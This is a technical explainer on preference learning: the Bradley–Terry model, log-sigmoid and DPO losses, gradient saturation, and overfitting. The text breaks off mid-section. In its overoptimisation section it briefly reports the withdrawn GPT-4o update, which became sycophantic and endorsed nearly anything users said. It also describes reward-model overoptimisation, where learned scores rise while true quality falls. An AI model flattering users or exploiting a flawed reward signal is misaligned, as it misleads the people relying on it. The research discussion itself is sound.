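# Saturating loss functions in preference learning and overfitting

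## How do models learn from pairwise preferences?

Preference learning trains a model on comparisons between answers instead of on correct answers. Someone reads two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one, and training then makes the model more likely to give answers like the preferred one. Developers first train a language model to predict text from a very large corpus, then to follow instructions using example answers, and only then on comparisons. The best-known form of preference learning is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, credits with the success of ChatGPT's release. Part of its appeal is that comparisons are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) note in *Direct Preference Optimization*.

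A preference pair consists of a prompt and two answers, the one that won a comparison (the chosen answer) and the one that lost (the rejected answer). For InstructGPT, an early RLHF model from OpenAI, labellers ranked between four and nine answers per prompt, which gives between 6 and 36 pairs. Much of the data in use today is synthetic, with a strong language model judging the answers. For Olmo 3 and SmolLM3, two open models from 2025, the chosen answers came from a large model and the rejected answers from a much smaller one. Annotators sometimes also record how much better the chosen answer was, say on a scale from 1 to 5, but according to Lambert the most common practice is to discard this rating and keep only which answer won, so a slight preference looks the same in the data as a strong one.

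### The Bradley–Terry model and the log-sigmoid loss

A reward model is a network that gives an answer a numerical score. Developers usually make one by adding a small output layer to a language model. This layer turns the model's internal state at the last token into the score. The training labels record only which of two answers won, not what either should score, so training needs an assumption that connects scores to wins.

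The usual assumption is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952 and also serves to rate sports teams from their results. Each item has a positive strength p, and item i beats item j with probability p_i / (p_i + p_j). If the strength is the exponential of a score s, and c and r stand for the chosen and rejected answers, this becomes

P(c beats r) = exp(s(c)) / (exp(s(c)) + exp(s(r))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) = σ(z), where z = s(c) − s(r).

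Here σ is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The prediction depends only on the score gap z, so adding 100 to both scores does not change the prediction. The model gives each answer one fixed score, so it cannot represent a cycle in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A. Lambert calls the model a useful approximation that often works well.

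Training then follows the principle of maximum likelihood, which means choosing the network's parameters so that the labels actually observed come out as probable as possible. If the comparisons are independent, the probability of the whole dataset is the product of σ(z) over all pairs. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and flipping the sign turns a quantity to maximise into one to minimise. What remains for each pair is the log-sigmoid loss:

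loss = −log σ(z) = log(1 + exp(−z)).

If the chosen answer in a pair scores 2 and the rejected answer scores 1, the gap is 1, the predicted probability that the chosen answer wins is σ(1) = 0.73, and the loss is −log σ(1) = 0.313 (natural log). If the label were reversed, the gap would be −1, the predicted probability 0.27, and the loss 1.313. A network that gives both answers the same score predicts 0.5 and has a loss of 0.693, which is the starting loss of an uninformed reward model.

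Because of the logarithm, confident mistakes dominate the log-sigmoid loss. Predicting a probability of 0.01 for the preferred answer gives a loss of 4.6, while predicting 0.27 gives a loss of 1.3. If the objective were instead to maximise the average predicted probability, the first prediction would be only slightly worse than the second.

A single label gives little information about a probability such as the 0.73 above. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) gives an example in which one option has a true reward of 1 and another has a true reward of 0. If people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, the better option wins 73% of comparisons. A dataset that compares the two once records only a win for one of them. Estimating the 0.73 requires many comparisons of the same or similar answers.

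### Reference models and KL divergence

A reward model only scores answers. To get better answers from a language model, developers either sample several and keep the one with the highest score (best-of-n sampling) or train the language model with reinforcement learning to write higher-scoring answers. Both methods need a limit on how strongly they optimize the score. Rafailov and colleagues explain that the reward model is accurate only on answers resembling those it learned from, and that without a limit the language model can end up repeating a few high-scoring answers.

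The limit takes the form of a distance from the reference model, the model from which preference training starts and near which developers want the result to stay. The standard measure of that distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two probability distributions P and Q over answers y,

KL(P‖Q) = the sum over all y of P(y) · log(P(y) / Q(y)).

KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Suppose a reference model gives each of two answers a probability of 0.5, and the trained model gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The divergence of the trained model from the reference is 0.9 · log 1.8 + 0.1 · log 0.2, or about 0.37 nats. Swapping the two distributions gives 0.51, so KL divergence is not a distance in the strict sense, although practitioners often call it one.

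Write π(y) for the trained model's probability of answer y and π_ref(y) for the reference model's, both for a given prompt. The objective of RLHF is then to maximise

average score of the model's answers − β · KL(π‖π_ref).

The coefficient β sets the price of moving away from the reference model.

### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, pursues the same objective without a separate reward model and without reinforcement learning. The derivation is short. After division by β, the objective is the average of s(y)/β − log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over the model's own answers. That expression equals a constant minus the KL divergence between π and the distribution

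π_ref(y) · exp(s(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Since KL divergence is never negative, the best possible π is exactly this distribution: the reference model, tilted towards answers with high scores. The value of β decides how steep the tilt is. A one-point advantage in score multiplies an answer's relative probability by 2.7 when β is 1, and by about 22,000 when β is 0.1.

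Computing Z would require a sum over every possible answer, which is hopeless for text. But the relation also runs backwards. Solving it for the score gives

s(y) = β · log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + β · log Z,

and because Z depends only on the prompt, it is the same for both answers in a pair and cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. The score gap becomes

z = βΔ, with Δ = log(π(c)/π_ref(c)) − log(π(r)/π_ref(r)).

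Here Δ, the log-ratio gap, is how much the trained model has raised the log-probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, compared with the reference model. Substituting βΔ for z in the log-sigmoid loss gives the DPO loss, −log σ(βΔ). At the start of training, the model is identical to the reference model, so Δ is 0 and every pair has a loss of 0.693. If β is 0.1 and training has raised the log-probability of the chosen answer by 4 and lowered that of the rejected one by 6, then Δ is 10, z is 1, and the prediction and the loss are again 0.73 and 0.313. The language model in effect serves as its own reward model, and the mathematical properties of the loss as a function of z are the same for DPO as for a separate reward model.

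In the ideal solution above, a smaller β lets the model move further from its reference, which is how β is usually interpreted. Real training runs stop well short of that solution, and a very small β can keep the model close to its reference because β also multiplies the gradient, making learning very slow. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, trained a language model of 4 billion parameters with four values of β between 0.0005 and 0.01 at a fixed learning rate. The model ended furthest from its reference at β = 0.002, with a KL divergence of 0.83 per token. The divergence was 0.54 at β = 0.01, and the model hardly moved at the smallest β. These runs used plain gradient descent; the adaptive optimisers that most developers use hide part of the effect.

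Rafailov and colleagues found DPO at least as effective as reinforcement learning on tasks such as summarisation and dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. In later comparisons that Lambert reviews, reinforcement learning performed slightly better. DPO is still widely used because it is simpler and takes less compute. Models trained with it include Llama 3 Instruct and Tülu 3.

### Overfitting and overoptimisation

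An epoch is one full pass through the training data. In four epochs over 10,000 pairs, a model processes 40,000 examples but has only 10,000 labels to learn from. To judge whether training has gone well, developers test the model on held-out data, which are pairs from the same source that they kept out of training. For example, Gao, Schulman and Hilton generated 100,000 comparisons for *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) and held out 10% of them.

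Calibration is agreement between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies. When a well-calibrated reward model gives an answer a 0.73 probability of winning, that answer wins about 73% of the time. Doubling every score changes calibration but not accuracy, because each pair stays ranked as before while the 0.73 in the worked example becomes 0.88. Gao and colleagues always labelled the better answer the winner, however slight its advantage, so their labels carried no information about confidence. After training, they rescaled the scores using a separate set of labels that did.

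A reward model overfits when it improves on its training pairs but gets worse on held-out pairs from the same source. For example, it might train on a cooking question whose chosen answer mentions oregano. On the first pass it may learn something general, such as that clear instructions tend to win. On later passes, one remaining way to lower the training loss is to learn that oregano wins, which doesn't help with other questions. The sign of overfitting is a held-out loss that begins to rise while the training loss still falls. Zhu and colleagues, citing InstructGPT's developers, note that a reward model can overfit after a single epoch. Lambert reports that training for only one epoch is the most common practice for that reason.

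Overoptimisation occurs when the learned score of a model's answers rises while their true quality falls. Gao and colleagues measured it in an artificial setting, using a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers to define true quality. They trained smaller reward models on its labels, then optimised a language model's answers against one of them. The small model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and then fell. For best-of-n sampling, the gold score followed the curve d(a − b·d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial model and a and b are fitted constants, so the peak lies at d = a/(2b). They chose this formula using data with n up to 1,000 and then confirmed it at n = 60,000.

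OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 and withdrew it three days later. Lambert recounts in *Lecture 9* that the training included a reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Offline benchmarks looked good and test users preferred the new version, but it had become extremely sycophantic and endorsed nearly anything a user told it.

Held-out pairs reveal overfitting but offer little protection against overoptimisation. A reward model can do well on every held-out pair and still give high scores to kinds of bad answers that appeared in no pair, and optimisation tends to find those answers. The two problems overlap, since an overfitted reward model is easier to exploit. In a 2022 Anthropic experiment described by Lambert, researchers split a preference dataset in half, trained a reward model on each half, and optimised a language model against the first reward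 model. After roughly 150,000 training samples, further gains on the first model stopped carrying over to the second. Both had learned from the same kind of data, so at least part of that divergence must come from chance differences between the halves.

The amount of preference data therefore limits how far optimisation can safely go. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a formula for this limit and test it with reward models trained on up to 300,000 comparisons. The achievable gain in true quality grows roughly as the square root of either the KL divergence or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. Ten times as many comparisons allow only about 2.3 nats of additional divergence.

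### A loss that should stop by itself

Overfitting is the harder of the two to explain from the form of the loss. DPO weights each pair's gradient by the probability the model still gives to the wrong answer, which is 0.27 in the worked example and shrinks towards zero as the gap widens. The same holds for reward models. Kruzhilov even models training on a pair as finished once its gradient drops below a small tolerance. On this account, a model would learn to rank its pairs correctly, the gradients would fade, and training would effectively stop on its own.

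The literature nevertheless describes the log-sigmoid loss as prone to overfitting. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), an overview of these methods, labels DPO "overfit-prone" and connects the problem with deterministic preferences, where the same answer always wins. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), an earlier survey, cites a small synthetic experiment by Azar and colleagues in which DPO overfitted and a squared loss did not. For reward models, Zhu and colleagues attribute overfitting to the loss itself when some comparisons are rare in the data. The loss therefore has a reputation for making models too sure of pairs they already rank correctly, even though its gradient shrinks toward zero on those pairs and should leave them alone.

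## When does the gradient of a preference loss vanish?

Training changes the parameters of a network in small steps that lower the loss. In gradient descent, the simplest method, the size of each step is proportional to the gradient, the slope of the loss with respect to the parameters. For a preference pair, this slope is a product:

slope of the loss in a parameter = (slope of the loss in z) × (slope of z in the parameter).

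The gradient of the loss on a preference pair is the slope of the loss with respect to the score gap z, multiplied by the gradient of z with respect to the parameters. At a given z, the slope depends only on the shape of the loss, while the gradient of z depends on the network and the two answers. A pair contributes almost nothing to training when either factor is close to zero. Most discussions of saturation consider only the slope.

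### The slope of the log-sigmoid loss

The derivative of the log-sigmoid loss, log(1 + exp(−z)), with respect to z is

−exp(−z) / (1 + exp(−z)) = −1 / (1 + exp(z)) = −σ(−z).

The loss always falls as the gap z widens, so a gradient step on a pair widens its gap even if the model already ranks the pair correctly. The size of the slope, σ(−z), is the probability that the model gives to the rejected answer. It is 0.993 at z = −5, 0.5 at z = 0, 0.119 at z = 2 and 0.0067 at z = 5. Beyond about z = 3, each further unit of gap divides it by about 2.7. As z becomes more negative, the size of the slope approaches 1, so a pair misranked by 50 gets almost the same push as a pair misranked by 5.

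This saturation is one-sided because the loss flattens for confidently correct pairs but keeps a steady slope for confidently wrong ones. A loss with two-sided saturation flattens for both.

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) point out in *Generalized Preference Optimization* that losses for training two-class classifiers can also serve as preference losses if the score gap replaces the classifier's output. DPO corresponds to the logistic loss, also called the log-sigmoid loss. Two alternatives to DPO, SLiC and IPO, correspond to the hinge loss and the squared loss. The table shows how strongly several losses push on the score gap, measured as the loss's slope with its sign reversed. A positive push widens the gap and a negative one narrows it.

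| Loss | Formula | z = −5 | z = −2 | z = 0 | z = 2 | z = 5 | Saturation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-sigmoid (reward models, DPO) | log(1 + exp(−z)) | 0.993 | 0.881 | 0.5 | 0.119 | 0.0067 | one-sided |
| Gaussian (Thurstone) | −log Φ(z) | 5.19 | 2.37 | 0.80 | 0.055 | 0.0000015 | one-sided |
| Hinge (SLiC) | max(0, 1 − z) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | one-sided |
| Plain sigmoid | σ(−z) | 0.0066 | 0.105 | 0.25 | 0.105 | 0.0066 | two-sided |
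| Savage | σ(−z)² | 0.013 | 0.185 | 0.25 | 0.025 | 0.00009 | two-sided |
| Squared (IPO) | (z − 1)² | 12 | 6 | 2 | −2 | −8 | none |

The plain sigmoid loss is one minus the predicted probability of the observed label, so minimising it maximises the average predicted probability. Its slope has magnitude σ(z)σ(−z), where z is the score gap. This peaks at 0.25 when the two scores are equal and approaches zero as z goes to ±∞. The log-sigmoid loss behaves very differently on misranked pairs. If z increases at a rate equal to the slope's magnitude, a pair that starts at z = −5 reaches zero after about 6 units of time under the log-sigmoid loss and about 158 under the plain sigmoid loss.

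That slowness can be useful, because a mislabeled pair is hard to distinguish from one that the model misranks. The log-sigmoid loss has a nearly full-strength gradient on both until the model fits them, while a loss that saturates on both sides has little gradient on either. Tang and colleagues report that the Savage loss, the square of the plain sigmoid loss, has been robust to outliers in ordinary classification. KTO, a method that learns from single answers rated good or bad, also builds its loss on the plain sigmoid.

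The Gaussian loss comes from the Thurstone model, which uses Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, where Bradley–Terry uses the sigmoid. Its gradient grows without limit as misranked pairs get further apart, and on correctly ranked pairs it shrinks much faster than the log-sigmoid loss's gradient as the gap widens. The hinge loss has a constant gradient up to a gap of 1 and zero gradient beyond it. The squared loss has its minimum at a gap of 1, so its gradient pulls larger gaps back towards 1.

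### A common error about DPO

*Group Orthogonalized Policy Optimization* (Wang, 2026) gives the size of DPO's gradient as βσ(z)(1 − σ(z)) and concludes that it vanishes exponentially for large gaps of either sign. The paper contrasts DPO with GOPO, the reinforcement learning method it introduces, whose quadratic loss has a gradient that does not saturate.

The formula is wrong for DPO because it gives the slope of the plain sigmoid loss, without the logarithm. Differentiating the logarithm adds a factor of 1/σ(z), which cancels σ(z) and leaves βσ(−z). The two expressions are nearly equal for confidently correct pairs (within 1% at z = 5), but at z = −5 Wang's expression is about 150 times too small.

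The confusion probably arises because σ(z)σ(−z) is also the curvature of the log-sigmoid loss, the rate at which its slope changes. *LSC-DPO* (Qu, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives both derivatives, with σ(−z) in the gradient and σ(z)σ(−z) in the main curvature term. At z = −5, σ(−z) is close to its maximum of 1, so the gradient is strong, but the curvature is nearly zero because the slope is barely changing. Wang uses the expression correctly for curvature elsewhere in the GOPO paper. GOPO's experimental results do not depend on the error, since they compare it with other reinforcement learning methods and not with DPO.

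*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) contains a related mistake. It gives the correct factor for reward models, 1 − σ(z), but says the gradient is largest when the two scores are similar. The factor is 0.5 there and rises towards 1 for misranked pairs, as the appendix of *APLOT* (2025) states.

### How far the gradient fades in practice

In DPO the score gap is z = βΔ, so the slope with respect to the log-ratio gap Δ has an additional factor of β:

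slope of the DPO loss in Δ = −βσ(−βΔ).

At the start of training, Δ is zero and the slope has size β/2. The coefficient βσ(−βΔ) multiplies both the term that raises the chosen answer's probability and the term that lowers the rejected answer's. So if the model widens the gap mostly by making the rejected answer very improbable, the term that raises the chosen answer's probability shrinks too.

Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, measured how far this coefficient, σ(−z), falls during training. They trained four language models on two preference datasets, Anthropic-HH and UltraFeedback, and averaged the coefficient over held-out pairs during the first 4,500 training examples. For the two smallest models, with about half a billion parameters or fewer, it fell by 44% and 47% on Anthropic-HH and by 63% and 68% on UltraFeedback. It fell by 16% and 21% for Qwen1.5-7B, and by only 4%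 and 5% for LLaMA-7B. The coefficient starts at 0.5, so a 68% fall leaves an average of 0.16 and a 4% fall leaves 0.48. Saturation was therefore substantial in the smallest models and almost absent in LLaMA-7B. These averages don't show how the coefficient varies between pairs. A dataset can contain many pairs with a coefficient near zero and some that the model still misranks.

The network's gradient can grow even while the slope of the loss in z shrinks. In a DPO run logged by Qu and colleagues, the average of σ(z)σ(−z) fell from 0.250 in the first 83 steps to 0.237 afterwards, which shows that the gaps were widening. Over the same period, the average size of the full parameter gradient tripled, from 30 to 90. Since the slope of the loss in z was shrinking, the increase must have come from the gaps becoming much more sensitive to changes in the parameters. Anyone who watches only the gradient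 norm, a standard item in training logs, could therefore miss saturation.

### How β changes the stopping point

Kruzhilov uses the extra factor of β to work out where training stops. He treats a pair as finished once the size of its slope in Δ drops below a tolerance τ, which stands for everything that ends learning in practice, including noise in the gradients, a decaying learning rate and a limited number of steps. Setting the slope equal to the tolerance gives the gap at which learning stops:

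βσ(−βΔ) = τ

1 + exp(βΔ) = β/τ

Δ* = (1/β) · log(β/τ − 1).

The stopping gap Δ* is positive only if β is greater than 2τ. Kruzhilov calls the range below 2τ the dead zone. The slope at the start of training is β/2, so if β is at most 2τ, the slope is within the tolerance τ from the first step and the model stays identical to its reference model.

Above the dead zone, the stopping gap first rises with β and then falls. With v = β/τ − 1, the formula becomes Δ* = log v / (τ(1 + v)). Its derivative is zero where log v = 1 + 1/v, which gives v ≈ 3.59. The peak is therefore at β ≈ 4.6τ, where learning stops at a score gap of z = log v ≈ 1.28. For larger β, the score gap at which learning stops grows only logarithmically, so the log-ratio gap Δ* = z/β shrinks. If τ is 0.0006, for example, the stopping gap is 0 at β = 0.0012, 464 at β = 0.00275, 275 at β = 0.01 and 51 at β = 0.1.

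Kruzhilov compared the formula with a fuller version of his sweep, which covered 14 values of β. The sweep again used plain gradient descent, on HelpSteer3, a dataset of human preferences. The table shows nine of the values. The last column is the formula's stopping gap at the fitted tolerance, τ = 0.00064, multiplied by a fitted scale of 0.35. The scale is needed because the formula describes a single pair, while the measured gaps are averages over many pairs.

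| β | KL from the reference, per token | Average log-ratio gap, measured | Average log-ratio gap, formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 0.04 | 16 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 0.35 | 28 | 0 |
| 0.0015 | 0.61 | 73 | 71 |
| 0.0025 | 1.00 | 152 | 150 |
| 0.005 | 0.84 | 120 | 135 |
| 0.01 | 0.54 | 75 | 94 |
| 0.02 | 0.29 | 45 | 60 |
| 0.075 | 0.07 | 22 | 22 |
| 0.3 | 0.01 | 12 | 7 |

The formula gets the overall shape right, with a peak between β = 0.0025 and β = 0.003, but fits less well at the ends. The dead zone has no sharp edge, since the model moved a fair distance at β = 0.001, where the formula predicts no movement. Kruzhilov fitted both constants to this same sweep, so the agreement shows that the formula can describe the data, but only other runs could show that it can predict them. The claim that β scales the gradient is better supported. It follows from the algebra, and the gradients logged at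 the first step were proportional to β to within about 2% over a twentyfold range.

### What adaptive optimisers hide

Most developers use the adaptive optimisers Adam and AdamW, which divide each parameter's step by a running estimate of the size of its recent gradients. This division cancels a factor of β common to all the gradients, unless β is so small that the constant Adam adds to the denominator outweighs the gradient term. Kruzhilov estimates that at the start of training this happens at a β of around 0.00001 in one run and below 0.000001 in another, and the threshold falls as training goes on. Developers usually set β between 0.01 and 0.2, so those who use Adam are unlikely to reach the dead zone.

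Adam does not cancel the effect of β on the relative weight of different pairs. If one pair has a log-ratio gap of −10 and another has a gap of +10, their score gaps at β = 0.1 are −1 and +1, and the misranked pair gets 2.7 times the weight of the correctly ranked one. At β = 0.5 the score gaps are −5 and +5, and the ratio is 148. A larger β thus concentrates training on misranked pairs, and the weight of correctly ranked pairs becomes negligible sooner. *ξ-DPO* (2026) makes the same point about a related loss, in which β changes both the weighting of the pairs and the scale of the gradient.

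Qu and colleagues designed LSC-DPO on the idea that the shrinking slope of the loss limits DPO. The method lowers β when the average score gap in a batch rises above a target and raises β when it falls below. With the target at z = 0.4, σ(−z) stays near 0.40 instead of declining. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a language model judges answers to instructions, the win rate corrected for answer length rose from 19.2% with DPO to 22.7% with LSC-DPO for Llama-3-8B, and from 17.2% to 22.1% for Qwen3-8B. Preset schedules for changing β reached at most 20.3% with the Llama model.

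The formula for the slope suggests that strong gradients do not explain the models' improvement. For a given Δ, the full coefficient βσ(−βΔ) is largest where z = βΔ = 1.28, the same value as at Kruzhilov's peak. Below that point, lowering β raises σ(−z) but reduces the product. LSC-DPO therefore weakens the push on the log-ratio gap when it lowers β to hold z at its target of 0.4. This is consistent with the logs, in which the average gradient norm was 73 with LSC-DPO and 90 with DPO once the control was active. The gain more plausibly came from the lower β spreading the weight more evenly across pairs, although Qu and colleagues did not test this separately.

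Their experiments also show that ordinary DPO is sensitive to β. The Llama model's win rate was 6.8% before preference training, and after it was 19.2% at β = 0.01, 8.7% at β = 0.1 and 6.6% at β = 0.8. Part of this difference is intended, because a larger β is meant to keep the model closer to its reference. The DPO loss does this by saturating earlier. At β = 0.8, a log-ratio gap of 6 is enough to bring the slope's sigmoid factor below 0.01.

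### A loss without the extra factor

Kruzhilov proposes dividing the DPO loss by β and shifting it so that it is zero at the start of training:

normalised loss = (1/β) · log((1 + exp(−βΔ)) / 2).

Dividing by a positive constant and subtracting another does not change which parameters minimise the loss. The slope with respect to Δ becomes −σ(−βΔ), which has size 0.5 at the start for every value of β. Solving for the stopping gap as before gives

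Δ* = (1/β) · log((1 − τ)/τ).

For a fixed tolerance below 0.5, the logarithm is constant, so the stopping gap is proportional to 1/β. The dead zone and the peak disappear, and a smaller β always lets the model move further, which matches the usual interpretation of β.

The normalised loss removes β's effect on the step size, which isolates its effect on saturation. As β approaches zero, the loss becomes the line −Δ/2, whose slope is the same for every pair. In Kruzhilov's runs, this limiting case was less stable than any positive β. As β grows, the loss approaches a hinge, whose gradient has full magnitude on misranked pairs and is zero on all others. For every finite positive β, the loss saturates on one side, as the log-sigmoid loss does.

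With plain gradient descent, Kruzhilov's new loss is equivalent to standard DPO with a different learning rate, and he does not present it as a way to get better models. He checked the equivalence by training with both losses at matching learning rates, and the validation curves nearly coincided. A comparison over eight random seeds on HelpSteer3 found no significant difference in benchmark scores. The practical benefit is that developers can tune β and the learning rate separately and compare loss values between runs with different β.

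### Small updates from similar answers

Each loss above depends on a pair only through its score gap, so its slope in z is the same for any two pairs with the same gap. Those pairs can still have very different effects on the network. *When Distance Distracts* (Xie, Bai and colleagues, 2026) traced this to how similarly the model represents the two answers in a pair.

The small output layer of a reward model, or score layer, computes the score as s = w · h + b, where h is the vector that represents the answer inside the model and w and b are the layer's parameters. The constant b cancels in the score gap, which leaves z = w · (h(c) − h(r)). The gradient for w therefore has size

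σ(−z) · ‖h(c) − h(r)‖,

where the double bars stand for the length of a vector. The update is the prediction error times the distance between the two representations. For w this is exact. For the whole network, Xie and colleagues derive an upper bound of the same form:

size of the full gradient ≤ σ(−z) · k · ‖h(c) − h(r)‖.

The factor k depends on the length of w and on how smoothly the network's representations change with its parameters. The bound assumes that parameter changes have similar effects on answers with similar representations. When they do, the steps that raise the chosen answer's score and the steps that lower the rejected answer's score nearly cancel.

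Suppose a model misranks one pair, with z = −1, whose representations are at distance 1, and correctly ranks another, with z = 1, whose representations are at distance 10. The gradient for w has size 0.73 for the misranked pair and 2.7 for the correctly ranked pair, so the pair that needs no correction gets almost four times the update. The score gaps differ even more, because a step on w changes a pair's gap by the learning rate times σ(−z) times the squared distance. For equal prediction errors, a distance ten times smaller makes the change in the gap a hundred times smaller.

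To test whether this matters in real models, Xie and colleagues sorted preference pairs into groups with nearly the same score gap. Within each group, the full gradient grew with the distance between the representations. They also compared the categories of RewardBench, a benchmark of preference pairs for testing reward models. Pairs in the reasoning category had the smallest distances and, on average, the smallest gradients. This makes sense because the rejected answer in a reasoning pair may be the correct program with one logical error. The two texts in a safety pair may have little in common, since one can refuse a harmful request while the other complies with it.

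Xie and colleagues ran their experiments only on reward models, but the same should hold for DPO. *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) analyzes a simplified version in which an answer's log-probability, relative to the reference model, is a linear function of fixed features, up to a constant for each prompt. Each update is the difference between the two answers' features, multiplied by βσ(−βΔ) and the learning rate, so similar answers produce small updates.

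Their remedy, NormBT, multiplies each pair's loss by a weight:

weight = μ / (‖h(c) − h(r)‖ + ε),

where μ is a running average of the distances in recent batches and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The training code treats the weight as a fixed number, so the model cannot lower its loss by changing the distances in the weight. Pairs that are closer together than average count for more, and pairs further apart count for less. For the score layer, this makes the size of the gradient depend almost entirely on the prediction error. It does not fully even out the effect on the score gaps, which under NormBT still move in proportion to the distance.

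Xie and colleagues trained two small language models as reward models, each on 80,000 pairs from two sources. The table shows their accuracy in percent on RewardBench's reasoning pairs and their average accuracy over its four categories.

| Base model | Training data | Reasoning, plain loss | Reasoning, NormBT | Average, plain loss | Average, NormBT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | Unified-Feedback | 75.4 | 80.7 | 72.3 | 73.6 |
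| Llama 3.2 3B | Unified-Feedback | 71.7 | 76.9 | 75.2 | 77.0 |
| Gemma 2B | Skywork | 77.5 | 80.7 | 78.6 | 80.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Skywork | 67.1 | 74.6 | 80.3 | 81.5 |

The gain on reasoning pairs ranges from 3.3 to 7.6 points and averages 5.3. The overall gain is 1 to 2 points because the other categories changed little or got slightly worse. Llama trained on the Skywork data, for instance, lost 2.2 points on chat and 1.1 on safety. Where the two methods disagreed, NormBT's advantage came mostly from pairs with similar representations, as the explanation predicts. NormBT also averaged higher than the variants with required margins or smoothed labels that Xie and colleagues tried.

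When Xie and colleagues removed the running average from NormBT's weighting, Gemma's reasoning accuracy fell to 65.0%, ten points lower than with the plain loss. Distances between representations drift during training, and without the running average the weights drift with them, which acts like an uncontrolled change in the learning rate. Limiting the size of large gradients, a common precaution that ignores the distance between answers, raised reasoning accuracy to 78.0%, a gain about half as large as NormBT's. Some of NormBT's improvement may therefore come from restraining the largest updates.

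Giving more weight to similar answers also assumes that their labels are reliable. If one of two nearly identical programs contains a bug, the label is informative, and a weak update makes little use of it. But if the two answers are paraphrases, the annotator's choice may be nearly random, and NormBT still strengthens training on it. Xie and colleagues make their argument for well-curated data, in which close pairs tend to differ in something that matters. However, the average reasoning gains were about as large on Unified-Feedback, a broad mixture of open datasets, as on the more carefully selected Skywork pairs.

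## Why do few labels push scores towards infinity?

Suppose that people prefer answer A to answer B 80% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the correct score gap is the one whose sigmoid is 0.8, which is log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39. The training data do not contain this 0.8. They contain a few labels, of which A has won some share q, and the average loss on those labels is

−q · log σ(z) − (1 − q) · log σ(−z).

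The slope of this expression in z is σ(z) − q, so the loss is lowest where the predicted probability equals the observed share, at z = log(q/(1 − q)). If A won two labels out of three, the best gap is log 2, or 0.69. If A won all of them, q is 1 and the slope is σ(z) − 1, which is negative at every finite gap. A larger gap always gives a smaller loss, so training has no minimum to reach. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, state the corresponding result for DPO's loss over a whole population, which is that the best gap is infinite wherever one answer is certain to win.

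When a pair has few labels, they are often unanimous by chance. If the true preference is 0.8, three labels all agree with probability 0.8³ + 0.2³ = 0.52, ten labels agree 11% of the time, and twenty agree about 1% of the time. A single label is always unanimous, so in a dataset with one label per pair, the best score gap for every pair considered alone is infinite. At a true preference of 0.8, that gap is in the wrong direction for one pair in five.

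In 1957, Ford found the exact condition under which maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model stay finite, according to Butler and Whelan's *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) states the condition in terms of a graph with an arrow from the winner of each comparison to the loser. The estimates are finite if and only if a path along the arrows leads from every item to every other. An unbeaten team breaks the condition because no arrow leads to it, and its estimated strength is infinite.

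Comparing more answers to the same prompt does not by itself keep scores finite. When one annotator ranks several answers, the higher-ranked answer wins every comparison, so no chain of wins leads from a lower-ranked answer to a higher-ranked one. *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) points out that even linking all the items through comparisons is not enough. The known guarantees also require enough comparisons and true scores that are not too far apart.

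### How fast the gap grows

The growth of the gap can be worked out exactly for one pair with one label. Suppose that gradient descent takes very small steps and that the gap is always equally sensitive to the parameters. With time t in suitable units, the gap grows at a rate equal to the size of the slope:

dz/dt = σ(−z) = 1 / (1 + e^z).

Multiplying both sides by 1 + e^z and integrating from a gap of 0 at time 0 gives

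z + e^z = t + 1.

For large t, the exponential term is much larger than z, so the gap is close to log t. The table's last column gives the average loss on fresh labels for the same pair if the true preference is 0.8 and the one training label favours the better answer.

| Time t | Gap z | Predicted probability | Slope size σ(−z) | Training loss | Loss on fresh labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
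| 4.4 | 1.39 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.223 | 0.500 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 0.898 | 0.102 | 0.107 | 0.543 |
| 100 | 4.57 | 0.990 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.924 |
| 1,000 | 6.90 | 0.9990 | 0.0010 | 0.0010 | 1.38 |
| 10,000 | 9.21 | 0.9999 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 1.84 |

The gap passes its correct value at t = 4.4 and keeps growing. By about t = 29 it has reached 3.3, and the model predicts fresh labels worse than a model that gives both answers the same score. If the single label favours the worse answer, the gap grows just as fast in the wrong direction, and the loss on fresh labels at t = 1,000 is 5.5.

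Each tenfold increase in training time adds about 2.3 to the gap. The shrinking gradient slows this growth but never stops it. Kruzhilov's stopping gap doesn't contradict this, because it depends on a tolerance that isn't part of the loss. In DPO at β = 0.1, a score gap of 6.9 corresponds to a log-ratio gap of 69. At that point the model has multiplied the odds of the chosen answer against the rejected one by about 10³⁰, so little of the intended pull towards the reference model remains.

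### Many pairs with shared parameters

In real models, the pairs share parameters, so training on one pair's label also changes the gaps of other pairs. In the simplest case, developers train only the score layer of a reward model. The gap is then z = w · x, where w is the layer's weights and x is the fixed difference between the two answers' representations.

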